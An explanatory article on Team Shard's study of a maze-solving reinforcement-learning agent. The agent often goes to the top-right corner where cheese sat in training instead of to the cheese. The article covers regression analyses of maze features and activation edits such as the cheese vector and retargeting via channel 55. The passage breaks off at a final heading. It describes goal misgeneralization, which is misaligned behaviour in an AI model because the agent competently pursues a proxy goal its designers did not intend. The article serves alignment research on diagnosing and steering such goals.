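# Team Shard's "Behavioural Statistics for a Maze-Solving Agent" and Goal Misgeneralization

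## What does the maze-solving agent do, and what did the study set out to explain?

*Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent*, by Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner, is a statistical study of a neural network that moves a cartoon mouse through mazes. It was published on 20 April 2023 on the AI Alignment Forum, a site where researchers discuss how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right part of the maze. When it was placed elsewhere in later mazes, the mouse often reached it, but also often headed for the top-right corner instead. Grietzer and Turner asked which features of a maze predict whether the mouse gets the cheese. Grietzer did the statistics and drafted the text, while Turner gave feedback, expanded the visualizations and ran further tests.

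Part of the work took place in SERI MATS 3.0, one round of a mentoring programme for people entering alignment research. Turner mentored Grietzer and Ulisse Mini in its shard theory stream, and the group was called Team Shard. Shard theory holds that training leaves an agent with several learned influences on its decisions, each more active in situations like those in which reward built it up. The April post is the last of four in Turner's series *Interpreting a Maze-Solving Network* (2023). It re-examines a result from an earlier instalment, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (the companion post), which Turner and Grietzer published in March 2023 with Mini, Monte MacDiarmid and David Udell.

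### Reward, discounting and policies

Reinforcement learning trains a system, usually called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes in an observation, acts, and receives a number called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The result is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action for any observation. A policy network is a neural network that computes those probabilities. The mouse's network never receives the reward as an input. Rewards shaped the parameters that produce its moves, but they play no role after training ends.

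Most algorithms count a reward for less the later it comes. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, write the expected return of a policy in the standard way:

$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_t\right]$$

Here $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The mouse's training used a discount factor of 0.999, so a reward of 10 counts for about 9.80 if it is 20 steps away and about 9.05 if it is 100 steps away. Walls affect this sum because they lengthen the walk. The straight-line distance to the cheese is not part of the sum, so it should not affect the choices of an agent that simply maximized discounted reward.

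### Goal misgeneralization

A trained agent can fail in a new environment by getting stuck or moving at random. It can also fail by competently pursuing the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues studied this second kind of failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They define goal misgeneralization as what happens when an agent earns low reward in a changed environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a reward $R'$ different from the training reward $R$.

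To make "acts capably" precise, "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" compares two explanations of the agent's path $\tau$. $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ is the probability of that path if it came from something pursuing a goal, averaged over many candidate goals. $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ is its probability under mechanical rules that link observations to actions without any goal, averaged over many such rules. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its test reward is low and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average. This comparison classified the cases correctly in a small grid world. But the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and the diagnosis for the maze mouse is based on watching where it goes.

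In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning and added the condition that the system must also be capable of the intended task in the new setting. They state that their definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally. "Goal" in this sense describes behaviour, and whether anything in the mouse's network corresponds to it is a separate empirical question.

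Langosco and colleagues name two preconditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and some proxy must track the intended goal in training but diverge from it later. They add that these conditions do not guarantee the failure. The goal the agent learns also depends on what is easy to learn with its network and training algorithm.

### The corner and the cheese

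The maze experiments adapt a game from Procgen, a suite of video games with randomly generated levels. In the original game, the cheese that the agent must reach can be anywhere in the maze. Langosco and colleagues fixed the cheese in the top-right corner, trained an agent, and then let the cheese appear anywhere again. The agent ignored it and went to the corner. "Go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" had required the same moves during training, so nothing in the training distinguished the two goals.

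The researchers then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a square region at the top right, with sides from 1 to 16 squares. The larger the region, the more often the trained agent found cheese in fully random mazes. But location still served as a proxy until the region was quite large, which somewhat surprised the researchers because the corner was by then an imperfect guide to the reward. Replying to a comment on the April post, Turner pointed out that a 15×15 region amounts to "anywhere" in many of the mazes, which are at most 25×25. He still found a few videos in which the agent trained with that region did not go to the cheese.

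Abdel Sadek and colleagues later built a similar game, with the cheese usually in the top-left corner, and varied how often it was somewhere else. Under ordinary training, the agent misgeneralized until about 10% of levels had the cheese away from the corner. They also proved a result that helps explain this. If returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a share $\alpha$ of training levels separates the goal of reaching the cheese from that of reaching the corner, a policy that only seeks the corner loses at most 1 on those levels and nothing on the rest. Its average return is therefore within $\alpha$ of the best possible. If training only gets within some margin $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, it can produce the corner policy when $\alpha \leq \varepsilon$. The proof shows that misgeneralization is possible under these conditions, but not how likely it is. The threshold also varies between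 games. In another of their mazes, where the proxy was a dish, 1% of separating levels was enough, and Langosco and colleagues got a large improvement from 2% in CoinRun, a platform game with a coin at the end of each level.

Researchers are still working out how to predict the goal from the training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in small mazes to seek an object of a given colour and shape. Some agents were then trained to seek a second object in a second stage. Brown and Young then offered each agent pairs of objects. One score per object correctly predicted which of the two the agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs, so the preferences were fairly coherent even though training had never constrained them. Values from the first stage also persisted through the second, so an agent's latest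 reward is a poor summary of what it will pursue.

### The n=5 network

For its main analysis, Team Shard used an existing network, one of 15 that Langosco and colleagues had trained. For each $n$ from 1 to 15, they trained one network with the cheese on a random free tile in the top-right $n \times n$ squares. Most of Team Shard's work concerns the $n=5$ network. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), the research paper that came out of the project in October, describes all 15.

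The agent's input is a 64×64-pixel colour image of the whole maze. The game grid is 25×25, and smaller mazes, down to 3×3, sit in the middle of it with solid wall around them. The mouse always starts at the bottom left. The image passes through 15 convolutional layers, in which each number depends only on a small patch of the layer before, so information moves across the image gradually. Further layers combine everything into probabilities for five actions: up, right, down, left and doing nothing. The network has 15 outputs because Langosco and colleagues used one design for all their games, and seven of these outputs mean "do nothing" in a maze. The network has about 3.5 million parameters.

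The agent has no memory and chooses each move from the current picture of the maze alone. It doesn't remember turning towards the cheese at a fork, so it keeps heading there only if each new picture also leads it to move that way.

The agent was trained with proximal policy optimization, a common algorithm that limits how far the policy can shift in each update. Reaching the cheese gave a reward of +10 and ended the episode. Training ran for 200 million steps over 100,000 generated levels. By the end, the mouse got the cheese in nearly every training episode. One commenter on the April post suspected that the network was too weak to reveal much about how capable agents make decisions. Turner answered that a version with a quarter as many channels (the grids of numbers that each convolutional layer computes) also mastered the training task, and that networks Mini retrained from scratch behaved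 similarly. Too little training or too small a network therefore seems unlikely to explain the trips to the corner.

During training, the cheese could be anywhere in a 5×5 region at the corner of the maze, so a policy that only walked to the corner square would often have missed it. Training therefore rewarded some sensitivity to the cheese's location, but under narrow conditions. Grietzer and Turner observe that training moves that led unambiguously to the cheese were almost always towards cheese near both the mouse and the corner, though they had not formally checked the training set for counterexamples.

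When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse's behaviour is hard to sum up in a rule. For the companion post, the team computed the action probabilities at every square of a maze and drew them as a field of arrows. In some mazes, the arrows lead to the cheese from every square. In one, they lead to the top-right corner from a square only three tiles north of the cheese. In some others, the mouse settles in a place that is neither at the cheese nor in the top-right corner. Turner's team at first dismissed such cases as exceptions to an account in which the mouse has two goals, "get cheese" and "go to the top right". The team later decided that this was a mistake, because the mouse often goes to the top-right region but the two goals do not cover all of its behaviour.

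### Decision squares

Many mazes provide no evidence about the mouse's choice because of how the game builds them. The generator uses Kruskal's algorithm, which starts with every cell walled off and removes walls one at a time, skipping any wall between two cells that a path already connects. The finished maze has no loops, so exactly one direct route joins any two squares.

The mouse's routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner start out the same. If they split, they never rejoin, because the mazes have no loops. There is therefore at most one square where the mouse has to choose between them, which Team Shard calls the decision square. When the cheese lies on the way to the corner, there is no such square. A mouse heading for the corner then reaches the cheese anyway, so its success is no evidence about which of the two attracted it. The training levels had the same ambiguity. The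 mouse has to choose between the two destinations only in mazes with a decision square, so the team confined its statistics to those.

### The first regression

After watching videos of the agent, the team thought it was more likely to go to the cheese when the decision square was close to the cheese, when the decision square was close to the top-right corner, and when the cheese was close to the corner. Each of these distances can be measured in several ways. Step distance is the number of moves along the corridors between two squares, while Euclidean distance is the length of a straight line that ignores the walls. "The corner" can mean the top-right square or the whole 5×5 training region. These variations, plus one measure based on the cheese's coordinates in the game grid, gave 11 candidate features.

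Grietzer fed them into a logistic regression, a model that turns a weighted sum of features into the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, here whether the mouse reaches the cheese:

$$P(\text{cheese}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = b + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_kx_k$$

A negative weight $w$ on a distance means the mouse is less likely to get the cheese as that distance grows. The fitting procedure penalized large weights, which pushes the weights of unhelpful features towards zero. The data came from 10,000 randomly chosen mazes, with 8,000 used to fit the model and 2,000 to test it.

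To choose among the candidates, Grietzer removed them one at a time and noted which removals hurt accuracy on the test mazes. Four did. A model with only those four was as accurate as the full one, dropping any of the four made it worse, and adding any of the others back brought no gain. The companion post reports these weights:

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Euclidean distance, cheese to top-right square ("corner distance") | −2.786 |
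| Step distance, decision square to cheese | −1.084 |
| Euclidean distance, decision square to cheese | −0.623 |
| Euclidean distance, decision square to top-right 5×5 region | +1.326 |

The model predicted the outcome correctly in 83.3% of the test mazes. Always guessing that the mouse gets the cheese would be right in 69.1% of such mazes, so using the four features reduces the errors by nearly half.

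The effect of corner distance, the strongest of the four, is easy to see in single mazes. In one example, the mouse takes a four-square detour to get cheese near the corner. In another, the cheese is farther from the corner, and the mouse passes up a detour of only two squares. The effect of step distance was unsurprising given discounted reward. Turner had wanted to test the effect of Euclidean distance to the cheese before the project began, because discounted reward gives no reason for it once step distance is accounted for.

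The fourth weight was positive, which implied that the mouse was more likely to choose the cheese when the decision square was farther from the training region. The team had expected a negative weight, because a fork far from the region looks less like the situations in which cheese had brought reward. The feature did have a negative weight when used alone and turned positive only when combined with the other three, but leaving it out made the predictions clearly worse. Turner and colleagues wrote that they were confused, and guessed that their statistical model was too simple. A reader, Dan Braun, warned in a comment on the post that when features are strongly correlated, even the sign of a weight can mislead. If that had happened with the fourth feature, the weights of the other three might be misleading too. In April, Grietzer and Turner went back to the data to see which of those three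 would hold up.

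## Which features of a maze predict whether the mouse goes to the cheese?

For the April analysis, Grietzer and Turner ran the n=5 network once in each of 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 mazes that had a decision square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so predictions based on a feature must be right more often than that to improve on always guessing "cheese".

The April post and the October paper differ on which mazes were included. Mini and colleagues write that they also discarded mazes with the cheese in the top-right 5×5 squares, to test behaviour in new situations. The April post doesn't mention this exclusion, yet it gives the same total of 5,239 and the same baseline. The mouse practically always gets cheese in that top-right region, so if the data include those mazes, some of the apparent effect of corner distance is just the difference between familiar and unfamiliar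 cheese locations.

### One feature at a time

Ten of the 11 candidate features are the step and straight-line distances between five pairs of landmarks. The eleventh is the straight-line distance of the cheese from the bottom-left corner of the 25×25 game grid. Grietzer and Turner fitted a separate logistic regression for each feature on a random 80% of the data, tested it on the remaining 20%, and averaged the accuracy over 1,000 such splits.

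| Feature used alone | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Euclidean distance, cheese to top-right 5×5 region | 77.5% |
| Euclidean distance, cheese to top-right square (corner distance) | 77.3% |
| Euclidean distance, cheese to decision square | 76.1% |
| Step distance, cheese to decision square | 75.4% |
| Step distance, cheese to top-right 5×5 region | 73.5% |
| Step distance, cheese to top-right square | 73.2% |
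| *Baseline: always predict "cheese"* | *71.4%* |
| Euclidean distance, cheese to bottom-left of game grid | 71.3% |
| Euclidean distance, decision square to top-right square | 71.2% |
| Step distance, decision square to top-right square | 70.9% |
| Step distance, decision square to top-right 5×5 region | 70.8% |
| Euclidean distance, decision square to top-right 5×5 region | 70.8% |

The six features above the baseline all had negative weights, so the mouse was less likely to get the cheese when the cheese was farther from the fork or from the corner. The distance between the fork and the corner made no difference to accuracy. However, accuracy can miss a feature's effect, because the model predicts "cheese" whenever the estimated probability is above 50%. A feature that lowers the probability from 80% to 60% is informative but doesn't change the prediction.

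Grietzer and Turner included the distance from the bottom-left of the grid as a minimal version of "close to the top right". The maze's top-right square changes position in the picture from level to level, and locating it takes a computation over the whole image, while a fixed position in the picture is easier to register. The failure of this feature is at most weak evidence that the mouse responds to the corner of the maze rather than to a fixed part of the picture, because cheese at the top left of the grid gets the same value as cheese at the bottom right.

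### Correlated features

Dan Braun's warning about multicollinearity in the March regression applies to any model that combines these distances. When a long walk to the cheese nearly always goes with a long straight-line distance, few mazes have one long and the other short. The regression has to estimate each distance's separate effect from those few mazes, so small chance variations in the data can change the weights a lot or even reverse a sign. Braun suggested plotting the correlations and checking how much the weights changed on different data.

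The correlation between the step distance and the Euclidean distance from the decision square to the cheese turned out to be 0.886. To measure the damage, the team computed variance inflation factors:

$$\text{VIF}_j = \frac{1}{1-R_j^2}$$

Here $R_j^2$ is the share of the variation in feature $j$ that the other features in the model can predict. A feature unrelated to the rest has a VIF of 1, and Grietzer and Turner treated values above 4 as a warning. In a model with corner distance and the two distances from the decision square to the cheese, corner distance had a VIF of 1.05, the step distance 4.64 and the Euclidean distance 4.66. The overlap between features therefore slightly more than doubles the uncertainty about the weight of each distance to the cheese, but barely affects the uncertainty about the weight of corner distance.

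The overlap is far worse in a model with all six predictive features. Mini and colleagues report VIFs of about 108 for the cheese's Euclidean distances to the top-right square and to the top-right region, which are nearly the same quantity. The other four features have VIFs between 5 and 8.

The team consulted a statistician, who knew of no quick, rigorous method for this situation. The statistician suggested adding and dropping features that were predictive on their own, seeing how the accuracy changed, and watching for sign flips.

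### The search for stable signs

Grietzer and Turner first put all six predictive features into one regression, averaged over 2,000 random splits, and then tried smaller and different sets. The weights in four of these regressions were:

| Feature | Six features | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner distance | −2.522 | −1.405 | −2.181 | −2.652 |
| Step distance, decision square to cheese | −1.200 | −0.577 | −1.211 | −0.911 |
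| Euclidean distance, decision square to cheese | −0.523 | −0.516 | −0.515 | −0.419 |
| Step distance, cheese to top-right square | +1.142 | – | +1.099 | +0.038 |
| Euclidean distance, cheese to top-right region | +0.282 | – | – | – |
| Step distance, cheese to top-right region | −0.003 | – | – | – |
| Euclidean distance, decision square to top-right region | – | – | – | +1.239 |
| **Accuracy** | **84.1%** | **82.4%** | **84.1%** | **84.5%** |

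In the six-feature test, corner distance and the two distances from the decision square to the cheese keep the negative signs they had when tested alone. The other features drop to about zero or turn positive. Grietzer and Turner got the same outcome when they repeated the test dozens of times, and the same pattern of signs in a second batch of 10,000 runs. The three features that stayed negative are the same three that had negative weights in March.

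The October paper prints the six-feature model's weight for Euclidean distance to the cheese as +0.523. This is almost certainly a misprint, since the surrounding text describes the feature as never changing sign.

A less trivial discrepancy is in the results of regressions the team ran on 200 random subsets of the features. According to the April post, the coefficients for the two distances to the cheese never changed sign, but the one for corner distance did a few times. Mini and colleagues write that none of the three ever did. The two accounts may describe different runs, because the paper draws its subsets from the six predictive features and the post does not specify the set. Either way, occasional sign changes would be weak evidence against corner distance, because its near-duplicate, the distance to the top-right region, can absorb its negative weight whenever both are in the model.

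Adding almost any fourth feature to the stable three raised the accuracy, but the gains did not accumulate when the team added several. The added feature also often had the opposite sign from the one it had when used alone. Grietzer and Turner decided not to interpret such features because their effects matched no intuitive mechanism. In March, the distance between the decision square and the training region had a puzzling positive weight, which they dismissed as a statistical artefact. One commenter had guessed that this feature was compensating for curved relationships that the regression treated as straight lines.

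The layout of the mazes suggests another explanation. Because a maze has no loops, the route from the cheese to the corner always passes through the decision square:

$$d_{\text{step}}(\text{cheese, corner}) = d_{\text{step}}(\text{cheese, decision square}) + d_{\text{step}}(\text{decision square, corner})$$

If a model already includes the step distance from the decision square to the cheese, adding the step distance from the cheese to the corner amounts to adding the step distance from the decision square to the corner. That distance carries much of the same information as the straight-line distance from the decision square to the training region. This would explain why the gains from the cheese-to-corner step distance and the straight-line distance don't accumulate. When the model includes both, the weight on the cheese-to-corner step distance falls from 1.099 to 0.038.

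The positive sign also makes sense on this account. With the cheese's location held fixed, the corner may attract the mouse less when the walk to it is longer. The distance would have a negative sign when used alone because forks far from the corner tend to go with cheese far from the corner. A sign flip can therefore reveal a real influence that a correlated feature had masked, and discarding the features that flip may have removed such an influence. Edited mazes could test this, but Grietzer and Turner describe edits only for the three stable features.

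### What the three-feature model predicts

With only the three stable features, the model is right 82.4% of the time and makes over a third fewer errors than the baseline. Its score $z$, which the logistic formula converts into a probability, is:

$$z = 1.355 - 1.405\,d_{\text{corner}} - 0.577\,d_{\text{steps}} - 0.516\,d_{\text{straight}}$$

Here $d_{\text{corner}}$ is corner distance, and $d_{\text{steps}}$ and $d_{\text{straight}}$ are the step and Euclidean distances from the decision square to the cheese.

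Neither the April post nor the October paper gives the units. They cannot be maze squares, because the mouse would then have less than a 1% chance of getting cheese five squares from the corner. Most likely, Grietzer standardised the features by subtracting each feature's average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of spread. An average distance then counts as 0, and a distance one standard deviation above average counts as 1. The weights fit this reading, because if the standardised distances roughly follow a bell curve, the formula implies that the mouse gets the cheese in about 71% of mazes, close to the 71.4% in the data.

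On that assumption, the chance of cheese in a maze with average distances is:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-1.355}} \approx 0.79$$

Raising corner distance by one standard deviation gives $z = 1.355 - 1.405 = -0.05$, or about a 49% chance that the mouse goes to the cheese. Lowering it by the same amount gives about 94%. Raising only one of the two distances to the cheese by the same amount lowers the chance to roughly 70%. But the two usually rise together, and when both are one standard deviation above average, the chance is about 57%.

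### Corner distance

Corner distance is by far the most useful of the three features for prediction. Without it, accuracy falls from 82.4% to 75.9%. Mini and colleagues also fitted the three-feature model to 13 networks, those with n from 3 to 15, using about 550 mazes for each. The weight for corner distance was negative in all of them, ranging from −1.212 to −2.286. They left out n=1 and n=2 because those networks did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5×5 squares.

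One reader was surprised that corner distance mattered so much, since convolutional layers apply the same filter everywhere. Team Shard replied that the relationship was not an artefact, but that the network probably does not use this exact distance. The single-feature results support that caution, because distance to the top-right region predicts the outcome slightly better than distance to the top-right square. We cannot tell from the statistics which of the two, if either, corresponds to something the network computes.

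### Step distance to the cheese

The regressions alone are weaker evidence that step distance matters. Dropping it lowers accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.9%, since Euclidean distance can replace most of its predictive value. The weight on step distance was negative in all 13 networks, but it ranged from −0.276 to −1.606.

Mazes that the team edited by hand provide better evidence. A regression finds associations, and any of these distances might be associated with something else that affects the mouse's choice. Editing a maze let the team change one distance, hold others fixed and see whether the policy changed. They rerouted corridors to lengthen the walk from the decision square to the cheese without changing any straight-line distance. This reliably made the mouse less likely to turn towards the cheese. Mini and colleagues show one such pair of mazes, in which the longer walk makes the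 mouse far less likely to pursue the cheese.

The team also made edits that changed corner distance and saw the expected effect. Grietzer and Turner call their experience with both kinds of edit extensive but not rigorous, and they do not report how many mazes they edited or how often the prediction failed. Even so, the edits are the main reason to believe that step distance and corner distance influence the mouse's choice rather than merely correlate with it.

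### Euclidean distance to the cheese

The Euclidean distance from the decision square to the cheese matters most for theory, because discounted reward gives no reason for it to affect the mouse's choice. It also has the weakest support. Dropping it lowers accuracy from 82.4% to 81.7%, a difference of about seven mazes in a test set of 1,048. Grietzer and Turner were somewhat encouraged that dropping step distance, which they were confident about, lowered accuracy by a similar amount. But in their second batch of 10,000 runs, dropping the Euclidean distance did not lower accuracy. This surprised them, since their other qualitative results had carried over.

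The results from other networks are similarly mixed. The weight was zero for n=3, 11 and 12, very close to zero for n=10 and 13, and positive for n=14. The effect may still exist in the networks with zero weights, because the fitting procedure pushes small weights to exactly zero and 550 mazes is a small sample. But n=5, the network the team studied most, has the largest negative weight of the 13 networks. A researcher who had started with n=11 or n=12 might not have noticed the effect.

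The n=5 results also show the problem that Braun described. The weights on step distance and Euclidean distance were −0.577 and −0.516 in the main analysis, and −0.348 and −0.745 in the smaller sample of about 550 mazes. Both pairs add up to −1.093. The exact match is luck, but it fits the usual effect of multicollinearity, which is that the total weight on distance to the cheese can be estimated much more precisely than its split between walking distance and straight-line distance.

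Hand edits have not settled whether the straight-line distance between the cheese and the fork influences the mouse's choice. It is hard to move either one without changing other distances too. Grietzer and Turner had made few such edits and found the results suggestive but hard to interpret. They ended up believing only weakly in this influence, and Turner wrote that he would no longer present it as a headline result of the March post.

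Mini and colleagues are more confident in the main text of the October paper. They write that Euclidean distance predicts behaviour even after controlling for step distance, and conclude that visual closeness to the cheese activates the pursuit of it. They are more cautious about the feature in their appendix, where they report that the conclusions held on a second dataset but leave out that dropping Euclidean distance had not made the predictions worse there. The April post's assessment fits the evidence better.

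### Long walks, large mazes and curved relationships

All the regressions predict whether the mouse eventually reached the cheese, which can differ from whether it chose the cheese at the decision square. The mouse picks each move at random according to the network's probabilities, so a long route gives it more chances to stray. If it had a 98% chance of making each correct move and never recovered from a mistake, it would complete a 10-step route 82% of the time and a 30-step route only 55% of the time. Step distance would then have a negative weight even if it had no effect on the choice at the decision square. Grietzer and Turner recognized this, and in their edited mazes they looked at the probability of the first move towards the cheese instead. They suspected that statistics on the network's outputs around the decision square would show the Euclidean effect more clearly, but gathering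 them would have taken substantial extra work.

Maze size is a further complication because it was not among the 11 features. Cheese can be close to the corner in a maze of any size, but far from it only in a large one. If the mouse does worse in large mazes for some other reason, the regression will wrongly attribute part of that effect to corner distance. Edits within a single maze avoid this problem because the size stays the same, but a regression would need maze size as an additional predictor.

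Monte MacDiarmid made heatmaps of how often the mouse found the cheese, by the cheese's horizontal and vertical offset from the top-right corner. They cover 10,000 mazes with decision squares and group the offsets into 5×5 patches, the least populated of which contains 35 mazes. The mouse always found the cheese in the patch that covers the training region, and beyond it, success clearly depended on the offset. MacDiarmid noted that the relationship is not linear and that the heatmaps are not direct evidence of causation.

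Logistic regression can only partly capture such a curve, because it assumes that each extra unit of distance lowers the score $z$ by the same amount. Grietzer and Turner list among their well-supported findings that the distances affect the mouse smoothly. But the regression assumes a smooth effect, so it cannot provide much evidence for one. A sharp drop in success at the edge of the training region could also produce a strong negative weight on corner distance.

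## What did researchers find inside the network?

The regressions relate the mouse's success to distances in the maze, but they don't show what the network computes. To find out, Team Shard recorded and altered the network's activations, the numbers that each layer passes on as the network processes an image. They did most of these experiments at one point about halfway through the network, where 32,768 activations are arranged in 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid that corresponds to the picture of the maze.

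### Channels that track the cheese

Grietzer looked through the channels whose activations changed when cheese appeared in a maze. In channel 55, the activations were positive around the cheese and negative elsewhere, and the positive patch moved whenever the cheese did. Setting the channel to zero made the mouse slightly but reliably less drawn to cheese in dozens of mazes, with no other visible effect. The team then inspected the channels by eye and found 11 that track the cheese.

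If these channels matter only because they carry the cheese's location, their activations should be interchangeable between mazes with cheese in the same place. Mini and colleagues tested this by resampling. They recorded the 11 channels' activations while the network processed one maze, then inserted those values while it processed another. The rest of the network ran as usual.

Across 200 mazes, inserting activations into the channels from a maze with the cheese somewhere else changed the most likely move at the decision square in 40% of cases. The move changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. That figure would have been 0% if the channels carried only the cheese's location, so they also carry a little other information that affects behaviour. A different cheese location need not change the move every time, because the most likely move may already suit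 the new location, or the mouse may ignore cheese there. When the inserted activations came from mazes with cheese at the bottom right, the mouse usually headed for the top-right corner, as it often does when real cheese is far from that corner.

The results were weaker when the team averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes:

| Channels resampled | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
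|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Turner had expected a larger gap than the one between 0.88% and 1.26%. An average over all squares is a crude measure, though, because most squares are in corridors where the cheese's location doesn't affect the best move. A bigger problem for the hypothesis is that, even with the cheese in the same place, resampling the cheese-tracking channels changed behaviour more than resampling channels the team had made no claim about. In the companion post, the team suggests that it had probably picked channels with an unusually large influence on the mouse's moves. The cheese's location is still the best single description of what the 11 channels contribute, but it's incomplete.

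### Moving the target

If the mouse is drawn to wherever channel 55 is positive, changing where the channel is positive should redirect the mouse. The team set a single activation in the channel to +5.5, a value they had tuned by hand on one maze, and left the other 32,767 activations unchanged. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked well for targets towards the top right and less well elsewhere. When a reader asked about the largest mazes, a team member guessed that editing about 11 activations succeeded about 50% of the time for the top-left corner and 14% for the bottom-right.

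For a more systematic measure, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese, targeted each open square in turn, and calculated how strongly the edited network favoured the direct route there. If the route has $t$ moves, and $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability of the correct move at step $i$, the score is the geometric mean of those probabilities:

$$P_{\text{path}} = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

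Taking the $t$-th root stops long routes from scoring worse merely because they have more steps. On 13×13 mazes, editing channel 55 alone gave an average score of 0.647, and setting one activation in each of the 11 channels to +1.0 raised it to 0.695.

These scores are not success rates, since a mouse that made each correct move with a probability of 0.647 would complete a direct 10-step route only about 1% of the time. In practice, the average combines squares the mouse reaches easily with squares it hardly ever reaches. Scores fell as targets got farther from the route to the top-right corner, though the edits scored higher than the unedited network at every distance. Scores also fell as mazes got larger, contrary to the team's early impression that larger mazes were easier to steer in.

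Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms outside the 11 channels. Part of the gap may come from the edits themselves, since one large number only crudely imitates the pattern that real cheese produces.

### The cheese vector

The team's first successful edit was even simpler and required no knowledge of individual channels. Turner ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. The difference is the cheese vector. Suppose a layer had only two activations, with values (1, 3) when the cheese is present and (0, 2) when it is absent. The cheese vector would be:

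$$(1, 3) - (0, 2) = (1, 1)$$

If the activations later in the walk were (4, 5), subtracting the vector (1, 1) would change them to (3, 4), and the remaining layers would use those numbers as input. The real vector has 32,768 entries.

The team computed the vector once per maze, with the mouse at the starting square, and subtracted it at every step. At the starting square, this necessarily gives the activations of a maze without cheese. It might not do so elsewhere, because the activations also change as the mouse moves. In tests on 100 mazes, the subtraction greatly reduced the probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square. Using random numbers of a similar size instead made the mouse's movements incoherent, so the effect did not come just from disturbing the network.

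Adding the cheese vector did almost nothing. To explain both results, Grietzer proposed that the vector affects the network's ability to detect cheese at one place in the picture. Subtracting it would hide the cheese, while adding it would strengthen a signal that is already clear enough.

This explanation predicts that a vector from one maze will work in another only if the cheese is in nearly the same place, and the team found this. One maze's vector made the mouse ignore cheese at the same position in a maze with different walls, but had no effect in a maze with cheese elsewhere. The vector worked only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. In some mazes, subtracting the vector produced the same behaviour as removing the cheese from the picture. In a few it did not, so hiding the cheese approximates the vector's effect well but not fully.

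In a follow-up post, *Maze-solving agents* (March 2023), Turner tried the method on the other networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. He had given an 80% chance that it would clearly work on at least half of them. It worked on every network that went out of its way for cheese, although the results were ambiguous for the n=2 network and less clean for the n=14 network.

### The top-right vector

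The same post, written with Grietzer and Lisa Thiergart, describes a vector for the corner. It started from Grietzer's observation that the mouse heads for the top right more strongly when a corridor reaches the extreme top-right corner of the picture. Turner therefore edited a maze to open such a corridor, ran the network on both versions with the mouse at the start, and subtracted the original maze's activations from the edited maze's. (The formula in the main text of the October paper has this subtraction the wrong way round. The paper's appendix has it right.)

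Adding the top-right vector made the mouse more likely to choose the route to the top-right corner. It also sometimes kept the mouse from settling in a dead end below the corner. In one maze, adding half the vector had a small effect and adding all of it had a large one, but adding five times the vector had little further effect, and at twenty times the mouse's moves no longer made sense. Subtracting the vector did not make the mouse avoid the corner, and Turner could not explain why. When Turner subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same time, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

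Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks a "priority" of going to the corner, and that the vector raises it. But the two mazes used to compute the vector differ only in their walls, so the vector may instead encode an open corridor at a particular place. One of Turner's puzzling results supports this reading. Top-right vectors generally transferred between mazes better than cheese vectors, but a top-right vector from a small maze sent the mouse to the middle of a larger one. Small mazes sit in the middle of the picture, so their top-right corners are near its centre. A vector that encoded a place, rather than a general preference for the top right, would send the mouse there.

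### A belief or a motive?

One commenter on the companion post similarly asked why the team described channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese, when it could simply encode a belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese should change an agent's beliefs about its location without necessarily changing what the agent wants.

Grietzer replied that each cheese-tracking channel seems to start a computation that makes the mouse more likely to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions, so the channels are not interchangeable copies of the cheese's location. For example, channel 42 affects behaviour only in certain parts of the maze, although editing channel 88 has much the same effect as editing channel 55. Ulisse Mini also found signs that later layers use channels 42 and 55 very differently.

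In another reply, the team questioned the distinction. They argued that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for whatever part of the computation draws the mouse to a target that is normally in the same place as the cheese. A signal for the target's location is part of that computation. They added that any motivation must eventually break down into parts that do not look like motives individually.

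The commenter agreed with that last point but thought the difference would matter for more capable agents. If an agent makes complicated plans, changing one of its beliefs could change its behaviour in many ways, so editing beliefs would not be a reliable way to control it, though editing its values might be. The team agreed that retargeting was unlikely to be a practical way to control very advanced AI, and said they were mainly interested in how training builds motivations.

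The experiments favour the commenter's description of the channels. Resampling tests whether the channels carry a location, and subtracting the cheese vector mostly makes the agent act as if it could not see the cheese. Both the location signal and this effect could exist in a network whose "motive" is entirely in later layers. Another commenter expected the subtraction to work at any layer where the network is still interpreting the picture, and to fail once planning has begun. The October paper says that the team identified circuits for the goal of reaching the cheese. It would be safer to say that the team identified inputs to such circuits, because it did not yet understand how the rest of the network used the channels. The companion post describes the finding in similar terms.

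### A channel for "go up"

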